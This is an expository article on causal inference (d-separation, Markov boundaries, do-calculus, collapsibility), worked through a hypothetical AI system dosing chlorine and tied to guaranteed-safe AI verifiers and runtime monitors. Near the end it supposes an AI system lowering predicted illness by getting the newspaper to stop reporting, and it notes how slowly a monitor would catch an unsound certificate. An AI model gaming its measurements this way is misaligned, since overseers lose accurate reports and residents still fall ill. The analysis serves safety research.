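# Causal sufficiency, Markov blankets and exogeneity as conditions for leaving variables out of a model

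## Leaving variables out of a model, and how that can mislead

Every model leaves out most of the world. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can usually omit what each household is cooking without harm. But some omissions make a model's predictions wrong in ways that more data cannot fix. Statistics, econometrics and causal inference (the study of inferring causes and effects from data) have each found exact conditions under which an omission provably leaves the predictions intact. The best known are d-separation, Markov blankets, causal sufficiency and exogeneity. They protect different things, because people use models both to forecast and to choose what to do, and an omission that is harmless in a forecast can lead to a bad decision.

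### Forecasting and acting

*Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) illustrates the difference with an insurer and an epidemiologist. The insurer wants to price a policy for a customer who drinks a glass of red wine a day. It needs the rate of heart attacks among people who drink that much, which it can estimate from records. Whether wine prevents heart attacks is irrelevant to the price. The epidemiologist is deciding whether to recommend strong incentives for adults to drink wine, and needs the rate among the people who would be drinking it once the incentives were in place. Suppose that wine does nothing for the heart, and that some social or economic factor leads people both to drink moderately and to live in healthier ways. The insurer can still use the rate from its records. An epidemiologist who used that rate would wrongly expect the incentives to prevent heart attacks,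 since the new drinkers would not have the healthy habits of the old ones.

The insurer's number is a conditional probability, $P(Y \mid A=a)$, which is how often $Y$ occurs among the cases where $A$ happened to equal $a$. The epidemiologist's number is an interventional probability, $P(Y \mid do(A=a))$ or $P(Y \mid do(a))$, which is how often $Y$ would occur if an outside intervention forced $A$ to equal $a$. When the model concerns an AI system, $A$ is the system's output, meaning anything it emits or does, and $Y$ is the outcome that a safety requirement is about.

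"Bias" here means the gap between the probability a model gives for the outcome and the true probability. What counts as the true probability depends on the use. It is the conditional probability for the insurer and the interventional probability for anyone about to act. This gap remains even with unlimited records, unlike the scatter that comes from having too few.

### A city's chlorine dose

In a hypothetical city, an AI system takes over setting the daily chlorine dose $A$ in the water supply, which can be high or low. Heavy rain $U$ falls on half of all days and washes contamination into the supply. The human operators it replaced watched the weather and chose the high dose on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The probability of illness $Y$ after a rainy day is 0.10 with a low dose and 0.05 with a high dose. After a dry day, it is 0.02 with a low dose and 0.01 with a high dose,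 so the high dose halves the risk in either weather.

The last two variables are $C$, the chlorine that reaches the tap, and $N$, a local news report about the water. The dose affects illness through $C$, and $N$ depends on both the dose and whether people fell ill.

A causal graph draws such a system as variables joined by arrows, here: $U \to A$, $U \to Y$, $A \to C$, $C \to Y$, $A \to N$ and $Y \to N$. An arrow means direct cause, which Spirtes defines by an imagined experiment. $A$ is a direct cause of $B$ if changing $A$ alone, with every other variable except $B$ held at chosen values, changes the probabilities for $B$. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the modeller included. Removing $C$ from the chlorine graph replaces $A \to C$ and $C \to Y$ with a single arrow $A \to Y$. The four illness probabilities above already average over tap chlorine, and leaving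 it out does not affect the comparison of the two doses.

The graph also carries information about which facts are irrelevant to which. Two variables $V$ and $W$ are conditionally independent given a third, $Z$, when

$$P(v \mid w, z) = P(v \mid z),$$

so that a person who knows $Z$ learns nothing more about $V$ from $W$. In the chlorine system, $P(C \mid A, U) = P(C \mid A)$. Rain is a clue to how much chlorine is in the tap only because it is a clue to the dose, and a person who has read the dose off the dial needs no clue to it. The rule called d-separation finds all the independences of this kind that a graph implies.

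Provided that the graph leaves out no common cause of its variables, and has no loops, the probability of any complete state of the system splits into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

$$P(u,a,c,y,n) = P(u)\,P(a \mid u)\,P(c \mid a)\,P(y \mid u,c)\,P(n \mid a,y).$$

### Setting the dose from outside

The factor $P(a \mid u)$ is the operators' habit of dosing high in the rain. If the AI system sets one dose whatever the weather, that habit no longer has any hold on $A$. The intervention $do(a)$ therefore deletes this factor, which amounts to erasing the arrow from $U$ into $A$, and leaves the others alone:

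$$P(u,c,y,n \mid do(a)) = P(u)\,P(c \mid a)\,P(y \mid u,c)\,P(n \mid a,y).$$

Intervening on one variable is assumed to leave the causal laws for the others unchanged, and this assumption is substantive. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, marks it by writing causal laws with the programmer's assignment sign ":=", which means that the law for a variable holds whether its inputs took their values in the ordinary course of events or an experimenter set them. Conditioning on $A=a$, by contrast, leaves every law in place, including the one for $A$. It selects the recorded days on which the dose was $a$, along with whatever weather those days tended to have.

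Adding up over tap chlorine, news reports and rain gives the probability of illness after an intervention, a sum that Pearl (2014) labels the adjustment formula. It is worth setting beside the conditional probability:

$$P(Y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid a,u)\,P(u), \qquad P(Y \mid a) = \sum_u P(Y \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a).$$

The two sums differ only in their weights. The interventional sum weights rain by its share of all days, while the conditional sum weights it by its share of the days when the operators chose dose $a$.

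Take 10,000 days of records. The operators dosed high on 4,000 rainy days, with illness following 200 of them, and on 1,000 dry days, with illness following 10. That makes 210 in 5,000, or 4.2%. They dosed low on 1,000 rainy days (100 illnesses) and 4,000 dry days (80), which makes 180 in 5,000, or 3.6%. In the records, then, chlorine looks mildly harmful. Under intervention the weights are one half each:

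$$P(Y \mid do(\text{high})) = 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 3.0\%,$$
$$P(Y \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 6.0\%.$$

A model that uses the logged rates as the effects of dosing makes the high dose look 1.2 percentage points worse than it is and the low dose 2.4 percentage points better than it is.

Each error is the product of rain's effect on the risk of illness and the difference between the share of rainy days in the log at that dose and their share of all days. After a high dose, rain adds 4 points to the risk, and rainy days make up 80% of the logged high-dose days against 50% of all days, so the error is $0.04 \times 0.30 = 0.012$. After a low dose, rain adds 8 points, and rainy days make up only 20% of the logged days, so the error is $0.08 \times (-0.30) = -0.024$. The bias would be zero if rain had no effect on illness or if the operators had paid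 no attention to rain. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, derive a product of the same form for linear models with Gaussian noise, multiplying the strength of the hidden variable's influence by how far the intervention shifts that variable's average. They also prove that when the best possible predictor of the logged data is used to predict what follows an action, its expected squared error is at least the square of this bias. In a system of several modules, the error can pass to downstream modules, where it may grow, shrink or cancel.

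### Why the records do not show the error

A model with no variable for rain passes every test that can be run on the operators' records. It forecasts illness after 4.2% of high-dose days and 3.6% of low-dose days, and those forecasts are also correct on new days under the same operators. But the records of dose and illness would be the same in a second city where rain is irrelevant and a high dose causes the risk to rise from 3.6% to 4.2%, which makes the low dose the right one there.

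*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. A demonstrator sees a fair coin $Z$, which the records omit, and always chooses $A=Z$. The outcome copies the action in one world ($Y=A$) and the coin in another ($Y=Z$). In both worlds, half the records of $(A, Y)$ are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). But setting $A=1$ makes $Y=1$ certain in the first world and gives it probability 1/2 in the second. In a companion construction with no hidden coin, the demonstrator never chooses $A=1$, so two worlds can produce identical records even if setting $A=1$ would have completely different effects in them.

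Ordinary measures of accuracy therefore don't help much in telling a good planning model from a bad one. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learned models that robots and other agents use for planning, includes a synthetic benchmark in which the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action enters the scene. Something other than fit to the records, usually an assumption, has to rule out wrong accounts of the world. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that all causal claims depend on assumptions.

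Logged data sometimes give the right answer. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name two requirements: no unrecorded factor may influence both the choice of action and what happens next, and the log must contain enough examples of each action the planner may want to consider. They think fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups qualify, because the log holds everything the controller knew when it acted. Models trained on videos of people generally do not qualify, because nobody recorded the actions and software has to infer them. The chlorine records meet the second requirement, since the operators tried both doses in both kinds of weather, but fail the first only because they have no column for rain. With that column, the adjustment formula recovers 3.0% and 6.0% from the same days, without an experiment.

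### A guarantee about a model

Leaving variables out of a model matters more when the model is used for more than advice, as it would be in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for making AI systems safe. Instead of testing an AI system on examples, its developers would equip it with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects in the model's terms; and a verifier, which proves that the outputs comply or bounds the probability that they do not. The world model has to cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification. Whether anyone can show that a model does this is a hard question.

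The model need not be complete, however. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, borrows a distinction from formal methods, the field concerned with proving programs correct. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies every truth. Safety guarantees need soundness. A model can be sound even if all it specifies about a component's temperature is that it is below 50 degrees. By this standard, a world model for the waterworks may leave out rain as long as what it implies about illness is still true.

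Waterworks are a realistic case. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications of such methods. It also gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing, as one form a specification might take. A simpler version is enough for the chlorine system, which is that the probability of illness must not exceed 4%, whichever dose the system sets.

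What the verifier then certifies depends on how the modeller removed rain from the model. Marginalising rain means averaging over its values, using the 50:50 weights of the adjustment formula if the system sets the dose itself. Fixing rain means modelling only one kind of day. Ignoring rain means building the model from doses and illnesses alone, so that the old operators' dosing habits in effect determine the weights.

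| Treatment of rain | Illness after high dose | Illness after low dose | Doses within the 4% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised | 3.0% | 6.0% | High |
| Fixed at dry | 1.0% | 2.0% | Both |
| Fixed at rainy | 5.0% | 10.0% | Neither |
| Ignored | 4.2% | 3.6% | Low |

The two models with fixed weather are true of the days they describe. Both correctly show that the high dose is safer, and a dry-weather certificate would be sound for a system that somebody switches off when it rains. The model that ignores rain ranks the doses in the wrong order, so the verifier certifies the low dose, which is unsafe, and rejects the high dose, which is safe. The verifier's proof is correct, since 3.6% is less than 4%, but the certificate is unsound because the illness figure implied by the model stops being true once the system acts on it.

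Illness followed 3.9% of days under the old operators and would follow 6.0% under the certified system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a runtime monitor for such cases, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup system when they diverge. Here the monitor would be slow to detect the problem. In the first hundred days there would be about six illnesses on average, where the model predicts between three and four, and even if the model were right, chance would produce six or more about 15% of the time.

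## d-separation: reading irrelevance off a causal graph

Leaving rain out ruined the chlorine model, but leaving out tap chlorine did no harm, and no calculation so far has used the news report. The difference comes from where each variable sits in the causal graph. d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional") is a rule for using the graph to identify which variables carry no information about each other once the values of certain other variables are known.

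### Chains, forks and colliders

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Every variable in the middle of a path forms one of three patterns with its neighbours: a chain ($V \to M \to W$), a fork ($V \leftarrow M \to W$) or a collider ($V \to M \leftarrow W$).

Information flows through a chain or a fork unless $M$ is known. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, an online reissue of a 1988 workshop paper, give the example of rain that wets a pavement on which somebody then slips. News of rain makes a slip more likely, but it doesn't change the probability for a person who already knows that the pavement is wet. A collider works the opposite way. A broken pipe can also wet the pavement, and rain and broken pipes are independent. But once a person has seen the wet pavement, learning that it rained makes a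 broken pipe less likely, because the rain already explains the wetness. Learning only that somebody slipped has a similar effect, since the slip is evidence of a wet pavement.

A set $Z$ of known variables therefore blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $Z$;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables that lie ahead of it along the arrows) is in $Z$.

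$Z$ d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. A single open path is enough to connect them.

### Dose and illness in the chlorine graph

Three paths join the dose $A$ to illness $Y$: the chain $A \to C \to Y$ through tap chlorine, the fork $A \leftarrow U \to Y$ through rain, and $A \to N \leftarrow Y$, where the news report is a collider. Before anybody learns anything else, the chain and the fork are open and the collider is blocked. Knowing $C$ blocks the chain and knowing $U$ blocks the fork. As long as nobody looks at the news, tap chlorine and rain together d-separate dose from illness:

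$$P(Y \mid A, C, U) = P(Y \mid C, U).$$

Suppose enough chlorine reaches the tap on 70% of high-dose days and 20% of low-dose days. On rainy days the probability of illness is 2% with enough chlorine at the tap and 12% without. On dry days the probabilities are 0.4% and 2.4%. These figures agree with the earlier ones. For example, the probability of illness on a rainy day with a high dose is $0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 0.05$. On a rainy day with too little chlorine at the tap, the probability of illness is 12% whichever dose the operators chose.

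Now suppose that the local paper reports on the water whenever people fall ill. When nobody falls ill, it still does so on half of high-dose days, because residents complain about the taste, and on 10% of low-dose days. Take only the rainy days with too little chlorine at the tap and a report in the paper. The probability of illness on those days is

$$\frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5} = 21\% \text{ after a high dose}, \qquad \frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.1} = 58\% \text{ after a low dose}.$$

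An analyst who compared these days would wrongly conclude that a high dose protects people in some way unrelated to the chlorine in their taps. Conditioning on the report, $N$, opens the path $A \to N \leftarrow Y$. Conditioning on a public meeting called because of the report would open it too, because the meeting is a descendant of $N$. So including more variables does not always make an analysis safer.

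### Soundness and completeness

A causal graph is shorthand for a list of claims. With the chlorine variables ordered so that causes come before effects ($U, A, C, Y, N$), the claims are that rain is irrelevant to tap chlorine given the dose, that the dose is irrelevant to illness given rain and tap chlorine, and that rain and tap chlorine are irrelevant to the news given dose and illness. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, which also dates from 1988, proved that if such a list is true, every independence that d-separation finds in the graph is also true. This property is called soundness. Their proof adds the variables one at a time and uses only four general properties of irrelevance, such as symmetry (if $V$ is irrelevant to $W$, then $W$ is irrelevant to $V$), so the result holds whatever the probabilities are.

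Geiger and Pearl proved the converse, completeness. For any independence that d-separation does not find, they construct a probability distribution that fits the graph and lacks that independence, so no other method that uses only the graph could find more. D-separation can still miss independences that depend on particular parameter values, for example when two effects happen to cancel. Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, a paper from 1995, proved that such coincidences have probability zero if the parameter values are drawn from any smooth distribution, including when the variables are discrete, as in the chlorine system. Meek adds that near-coincidences may still matter when data are limited.

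d-separation also misses some independences when one variable is an exact function of others, as an AI system's output often is. Suppose software computes the dose from a sensor reading by a fixed formula. Anyone who knows the reading also knows the dose, so tap chlorine and the pump's electricity use, which both depend on the dose, no longer carry information about each other. d-separation misses this because the dose is not on the list of known variables. Both 1988 papers describe an extended rule, ID-separation, in which a variable also blocks a path if the known variables determine it.

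Checking every path by hand is impractical in a large graph. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, first presented in 1989, give an algorithm that searches outwards from a variable, following arrows in both directions and stopping wherever a path is blocked. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

### Which variables a modeller can delete

The news report can go for a simple reason. Adding up the joint probability over its values gives

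$$\sum_n P(u,a,c,y,n) = P(u)\,P(a \mid u)\,P(c \mid a)\,P(y \mid u,c)\sum_n P(n \mid a,y),$$

and the last sum equals 1 whatever the paper's habits are. The same step then removes any other variable that has no arrows left coming out of it, provided that nobody has observed it or wants its probability. Repeating it deletes everything that is an ancestor neither of the outcome nor of anything observed (an ancestor of a variable is one from which arrows lead forwards to it).

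In *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation*, Baker and Boult (2013, originally 1990) call such variables barren and stress that they need not be independent of the outcome. The news report is strong evidence about illness, but it doesn't affect the calculation until somebody reads it. If a runtime monitor later starts to read the news, $N$ has to go back into the model. Baker and Boult's simplest remedy for evidence that arrives piecemeal is to prune the original network again each time, so the developers have to keep the original.

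A modeller can also drop any variable that the known variables d-separate from the outcome, because its value adds nothing to the forecast. A forecaster of illness who has readings from a rain gauge and a chlorine sensor at the tap can ignore the dosing log. A target's Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. Baker and Boult prove that deleting both kinds of variable leaves the smallest network that can be justified from the graph alone.

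d-separation can test whether a variable's probabilities matter, which is a separate question from whether its value matters. Geiger and colleagues give the variable an imaginary extra parent that stands for its probabilities, then check whether d-separation cuts this parent off from the outcome. In the forecast $P(Y \mid a)$, the imaginary parent of $A$ connects to illness through $A \leftarrow U \to Y$, because $A$ is a collider whose value is known. The operators' dosing habit therefore affects the forecast, but not the result of $do(a)$. To predict that result, a verifier who knows how rain and tap chlorine affect illness doesn't need a model of the old operators.

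Rain is harder to remove. Once the AI system sets the dose, rain no longer lies on an open path from dose to illness, but it still affects the risk of illness. Lin and Druzdzel (2013), in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks*, originally from 1997, call such a variable a nuisance node and remove it by averaging over its values in the probabilities of the variable it directly affects. Averaged over rain, the probability of illness is 1.2% with enough chlorine at the tap and 7.2% without, and both figures depend on how often it rains. A model with only dose, tap chlorine and illness then gives $0.7 \times 1.2\% + 0.3 \times 7.2\% = 3.0\%$ for the high dose and 6.0% for the low one, as before.

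Lin and Druzdzel used these techniques to split a medical network of 360 variables into small overlapping pieces, which reduced the average time for a full update from 464 seconds to between 24 and 32 seconds.

Deleting variables needs more care when the aim is to estimate the effect of an action from data. *Clustering and Pruning in Causal Data Fusion* (Tabell, Tikka and Karvanen, 2025) proves that an analyst can remove any variable that is not an ancestor of the outcome, as long as none of the data sets was collected under a condition on that variable. For example, the analyst cannot delete $N$ if the city recorded illness only on days with a news report, because the figures of 21% and 58% would then distort the estimate. The paper also proves that, under a similar condition, the analyst can remove groups of variables that connect to the rest of the graph through a single variable. Air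 pressure affects illness only by bringing rain, so a modeller who knows how often it rains can leave out air pressure.

### Outputs that cannot affect the outcome

Many of an AI system's outputs have no bearing on a particular safety requirement, and d-separation gives an exact condition for leaving them out. It comes from do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that mix observations and interventions, which Pearl (2013) set out in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 paper. Write $G_{\overline{X}}$ for the graph $G$ with all arrows into $X$ erased. Rule 1 removes an observation $z$:

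$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } X \text{ and } W \text{ d-separate } Y \text{ from } Z \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}.$$

This is ordinary d-separation, applied to the world as it is after the intervention on $X$. Rule 3 removes an action:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } X \text{ and } W \text{ d-separate } Y \text{ from } Z \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}},$$

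where $Z(W)$ contains the members of $Z$ that are not ancestors of $W$ in $G_{\overline{X}}$. Pearl justifies the rule by adding a switch to the graph that is either idle or sets $Z$ to some value. If d-separation cuts the switch off from $Y$, then using it cannot change the probability of $Y$.

In the simplest case, there are no other actions or observations and there is no directed path from $Z$ to $Y$. Once the arrows into $Z$ are removed, every path from $Z$ to $Y$ starts with an arrow pointing away from $Z$. Since none of these paths can point forwards all the way to $Y$, each must contain a collider, where two arrows meet head to head. The collider blocks the path because nothing is observed, so $P(y \mid do(z)) = P(y)$.

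Suppose human operators still set the dose, and the AI system publishes a daily bulletin that nobody acts on. The bulletin warns of storms on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. Illness follows 5.6% of days with a warning and 2.2% of days without, because warnings are more common on rainy days. If the system were forced to issue a warning every day, illness would stay at its overall rate of 3.9%. A world model used to keep illness under a limit can therefore leave out the bulletin, however strongly it correlates with illness in the records. But if some residents boil their water after a warning, a chain of arrows leads from the bulletin to illness, and the rule no longer applies.

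Whether rule 3 applies depends on the observations $W$. If a storm warning and illness can each prompt a news report, then on days with a report, a forced warning is associated with less illness, because the warning already explains the report. An auditor who looked only at those days would wrongly conclude that the warning had prevented illness. Rule 3's condition fails here because the warning and illness are both causes of the report, which the auditor has observed.

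The remaining rule, rule 2, gives the condition for treating an action like an observation. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) includes a proof that rule 1 follows from the other two, since an observation can be treated as an action and then deleted. If the three rules cannot turn the effect of an action into an expression without $do$, then the graph and observational data do not determine that effect (Pearl, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, 2012). The conditions also cannot be loosened, because whenever one of them fails, some model that fits the graph violates the corresponding equation (*Front-door Reducibility*, 2025).

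Ordinary causal graphs have no loops, which makes it hard to represent a system whose outputs affect its future inputs. Giving each variable a separate copy for each day often solves the problem. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) instead restates the three rules for graphs with loops, using a modified criterion called σ-separation. The rules also require positivity, which means roughly that every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026), which extends the calculus to selectively recorded data, calls such conditions essential to its soundness.

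### Collapsibility

Many analysts drop a variable from a statistical model and put it back if the estimate changes. This checks for collapsibility. A measure of association between dose and illness is collapsible over a variable $V$ if its value with $V$ left out equals its value within each level of $V$, or the average of those values if they differ. The difference in risk between two doses is collapsible over $V$ if $V$ is independent of the dose, or if $V$ is irrelevant to illness once the dose is known. Neither condition holds for rain in the operators' records. The high dose is associated with 5 points less risk on rainy days and 1 point less on dry days, but 0.6 points more when rain is left out.

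In that example, the estimate moves because rain confounds it. Confounding means that an association differs from the effect of acting, $P(Y \mid a) \neq P(Y \mid do(a))$, but an estimate can move without confounding. Suppose the AI system picks the dose by tossing a coin, so the dose has no common cause with any other variable. Let the outcome be whether residents complain about the water, and measure the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a complaint after a high dose divided by the odds after a low one. The odds of a complaint are the probability of a complaint divided by the probability of no complaint.

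| Days | Complaints after low dose | Complaints after high dose | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 80% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Dry | 50% | 20% | 0.25 |
| All | 65% | 35% | 0.29 |

The 65% and 35% are exactly the probabilities that the two doses produce, averaged over the weather. Dropping rain still changes the odds ratio from 0.25 to 0.29, because odds do not average the way probabilities do. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives its results as odds ratios, so a coefficient that shifts when a variable is dropped is poor evidence of confounding.

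Dropping tap chlorine from the model causes a different kind of false alarm. On days with the same weather and the same chlorine at the tap, the dose makes no difference to illness, so the model shows the dose's whole effect only when tap chlorine is left out. Leaving it out changes the estimate a lot but is still right for anyone choosing a dose. A steady estimate doesn't show that the model is right, either. If a model already lacks rain, dropping the day of the week will probably leave the estimate unchanged and the model just as wrong.

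### Variables that nobody drew

d-separation starts from a graph that somebody has already drawn. Take away rain, tap chlorine and the news, and the chlorine graph is just $A \to Y$. There are no arrows into $A$ to erase, so the rules equate the effect of setting a dose with the recorded rate, the same error that led the verifier to certify the wrong dose. The graph also implies no independence that the records could contradict.

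d-separation is sound only relative to the list of claims behind the graph, so its soundness does not protect against a common cause that the graph leaves out. Geiger and Pearl describe that list as coming from an expert, and Lin and Druzdzel treat relevance as relative to the model. In Pearl's 1994 account, each variable is a function of its causes in the graph and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of each other. Leaving out a cause that affects only illness does no harm, because it becomes part of illness's disturbance. But if rain affects both dose and illness and is left out, it enters both disturbances, which makes them dependent and violates the assumption.

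A variable drawn in the graph can also include an unrecorded one. Suppose a modeller draws one variable, "weather", to cover temperature and rain, but the city logged only temperature. If the modeller treats weather as recorded, the adjustment formula seems to give the effect of the dose, even though the temperature records cannot correct for rain. Tabell and colleagues give an abstract example of this mistake, and their conditions for merging variables rule it out. But to apply those conditions, the modeller must know that part of the merged variable is unrecorded.

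Drawing too many arrows is safer than drawing too few, because an unnecessary arrow can only remove independences from the graph, and those that d-separation still implies remain true. A cautious modeller could also add an unnamed common cause of dose and illness, in case there is one. The graph would then be right about the chlorine system even if nobody had thought of rain, but records of dose and illness alone would no longer be enough to work out the effect of either dose on illness.

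## Markov blankets: what makes every other variable irrelevant to a prediction

A forecaster usually has one target, such as illness, and wants to know which of all the other variables are worth measuring. A Markov blanket of $Y$ is a set of variables $B$ that makes all the remaining variables, $R$, irrelevant to predicting it:

$$P(y \mid b, r) = P(y \mid b).$$

The set of all other variables is always a Markov blanket, and adding variables to a blanket gives another blanket. A Markov boundary, which is a blanket that contains no smaller blanket, is more useful.

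### The boundary of illness

In a causal graph with no omitted common causes, a variable's Markov boundary consists of its parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and its children's other parents. Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper (2021), in *Causal Markov Boundaries*, give this form for any distribution that is faithful to the graph, which means that all its independences come from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. The children's other parents are included because each child is a collider on the path between them and the variable, so knowing the child opens that path and the forecaster needs to know them as well.

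In the chlorine graph, the parents of illness are tap chlorine and rain. Its child is the news report, whose other parent is the dose. The Markov boundary of illness therefore contains all four of the other variables, and a forecaster who knows their values can ignore only more distant variables, such as air pressure, the pump's electricity use or a public meeting called because of the report. The dose is in the boundary only because the report is, so without the report a forecaster needs only rain and tap chlorine.

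A boundary depends on which variables are listed. If the log also lacks rain, the dose returns to the boundary, this time because it helps indicate whether it rained. On days with too little chlorine at the tap, illness follows 10.1% of the operators' high doses, most of which they chose in the rain, and 4.3% of their low doses.

The boundary can also be described without a graph. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid S)$ measures how much uncertainty about $Y$ remains, on average, after the variables in $S$ are known. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) proves that if the distribution is faithful and no common cause is missing, the boundary is the only minimal set with the lowest possible conditional entropy. Adding more variables to it leaves the entropy unchanged. An algorithm can therefore search for the boundary by comparing how well different sets of variables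 predict the target.

### When there is more than one boundary

Suppose the waterworks has two sensors at the tap, and both always show correctly whether the water has enough chlorine. The log records their readings instead of the chlorine, and nobody records the news. Rain and the first sensor form a Markov boundary of illness, and so do rain and the second sensor, because either sensor helps predict illness but adds nothing once the other is known.

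The intersection property fails here. It requires that if $V$ is irrelevant to $Y$ once $W$ and $Z$ are known, and $W$ is irrelevant once $V$ and $Z$ are known, then $V$ and $W$ together are irrelevant given $Z$ alone. With rain as $Z$, the two sensors meet both conditions, but together they are relevant. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) describes the property as sufficient for a unique boundary and notes that it holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability. It isn't necessary for uniqueness. The chlorine system rules out one combination, illness without a news report, but its boundary is still unique.

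d-separation itself has the intersection property, and *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference* (2012) uses this to prove that the boundary a modeller reads off a graph is unique. Extra boundaries come from independences that the graph does not show, such as those between exact copies.

*Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) calls the sensors' relationship equivalent information, and gives an example with four Markov boundaries. One variable is interchangeable with another, and a third is interchangeable with a pair, so two of the boundaries have three members and two have four. Each boundary is minimal in that no member is redundant, but another boundary may be smaller.

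*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that a target has a unique boundary exactly when the variables common to all its boundaries form a boundary by themselves. These common variables are the ones that still carry information about the target when all other variables are known. In the two-sensor log, rain is the only such variable, and it is not a blanket by itself, so the boundary is not unique.

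How often this happens depends on the data. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) considers inputs that are shares of a whole, so any one of them can be calculated from the rest. If there are four shares and the outcome depends only on the sum of the first two, the last two predict it equally well, because the two sums add up to the whole. The paper argues that such exact coincidences should be vanishingly rare in real data, but engineers install duplicate sensors on purpose. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* finds that the intersection property rarely holds in embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words.

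A modeller's choice of boundary does not affect forecasts under unchanged conditions, but it matters once something changes. If the first sensor sticks at "enough", the model that uses it makes wrong predictions, while the model that uses the second sensor is unaffected. No test on the old log could have distinguished the two models.

An imperfect sensor also changes the boundary. Suppose there is only one sensor and its reading is wrong on 10% of days. The dose is then back in the boundary, because it helps predict illness even when the rain and the reading are known. On rainy days when the sensor shows enough chlorine, the probability of illness is 2.5% after a high dose and 5.1% after a low one, since the reading is more likely to be a mistake after a low dose.

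### Why a good forecast can be a bad guide to action

A forecaster who observes without intervening needs only the boundary. The best possible forecast is the probability of illness given every recorded variable, and that equals its probability given the boundary alone. This holds whether the members of the boundary are causes or effects of illness.

Somebody who acts on the forecast has to be more careful. Take a model whose only inputs are the dose and the news report. On days with a report, it correctly gives an 8% probability of illness after a high dose and 27% after a low one. On days without a report, it correctly gives zero, since the paper reports every illness. The model is perfectly calibrated, so illness follows 8% of the logged days for which it predicts 8%, and likewise for its other predictions. But an AI system that chose its outputs to minimise the predicted illness, and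 had some influence over the paper, would do best by getting the paper to stop reporting. The prediction would then be zero, even though people would fall ill as often as before.

Removing the effects of illness isn't enough to fix this. Without the news, the boundary is rain and tap chlorine, and a modeller who kept only those two would leave out the dose, which is the thing to be decided. If the log lacks rain, the dose is in the boundary but its role is misleading. If the system set the dose regardless of the weather, illness would follow 7.2% of days with too little chlorine at the tap, whichever dose it chose. The figures of 10.1% and 4.3% wrongly suggest that a high dose more than doubles the risk on those days.

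Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin (2023) therefore treat finding the boundary of an outcome and finding its causes as separate tasks in *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery*. In the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the boundary of $Y$ contains both of the other variables, but only $X_1$ is a cause. Their method distinguishes causes from other variables in the boundary by assuming something about how $Y$ arises, for example that it equals some function of its causes plus independent noise. Under that assumption, the errors from predicting $Y$ with $X_1$ are independent of $X_1$, but the errors from predicting $Y$ with $X_2$ usually depend on $X_2$, which rules out $X_2$ as the cause. This test fails in some special cases, including linear relationships with Gaussian noise, where both directions fit equally well.

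The method still works when some of the other variables share a hidden common cause, but not when $Y$ shares one with one of its direct causes. Rain would be a hidden common cause of this second kind if it were not recorded.

### Causal Markov boundaries

Triantafillou and colleagues look for the Markov boundary's counterpart in decision-making, a minimal set of variables that gives the best available prediction of an outcome after an intervention. Their example is a doctor choosing a treatment for a particular patient. They consider only covariates whose values are settled before the treatment, because later values can't inform the choice. In the chlorine system, this rules out tap chlorine and the news report.

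If the analyst had unlimited experimental data, the answer would be the ordinary boundary of the outcome in the graph with all arrows into the action erased. The authors call this the interventional Markov boundary. With observational data alone, it may be unusable, because the records may not determine the effect of the action given those covariates. They therefore define a causal Markov boundary as the action together with a set of covariates $W$ that meets three conditions:

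- the graph and the observational data determine $P(Y \mid do(a), w)$;
- adding any other recorded covariates either leaves this prediction unchanged or makes it impossible to determine;
- no smaller part of $W$ gives the same prediction.

The causal Markov boundary of illness is the dose and rain if the log includes rain, but illness has no causal Markov boundary if the log omits it. The paper's example of how this can happen has the same pattern, in which the action affects the outcome and a hidden common cause affects both.

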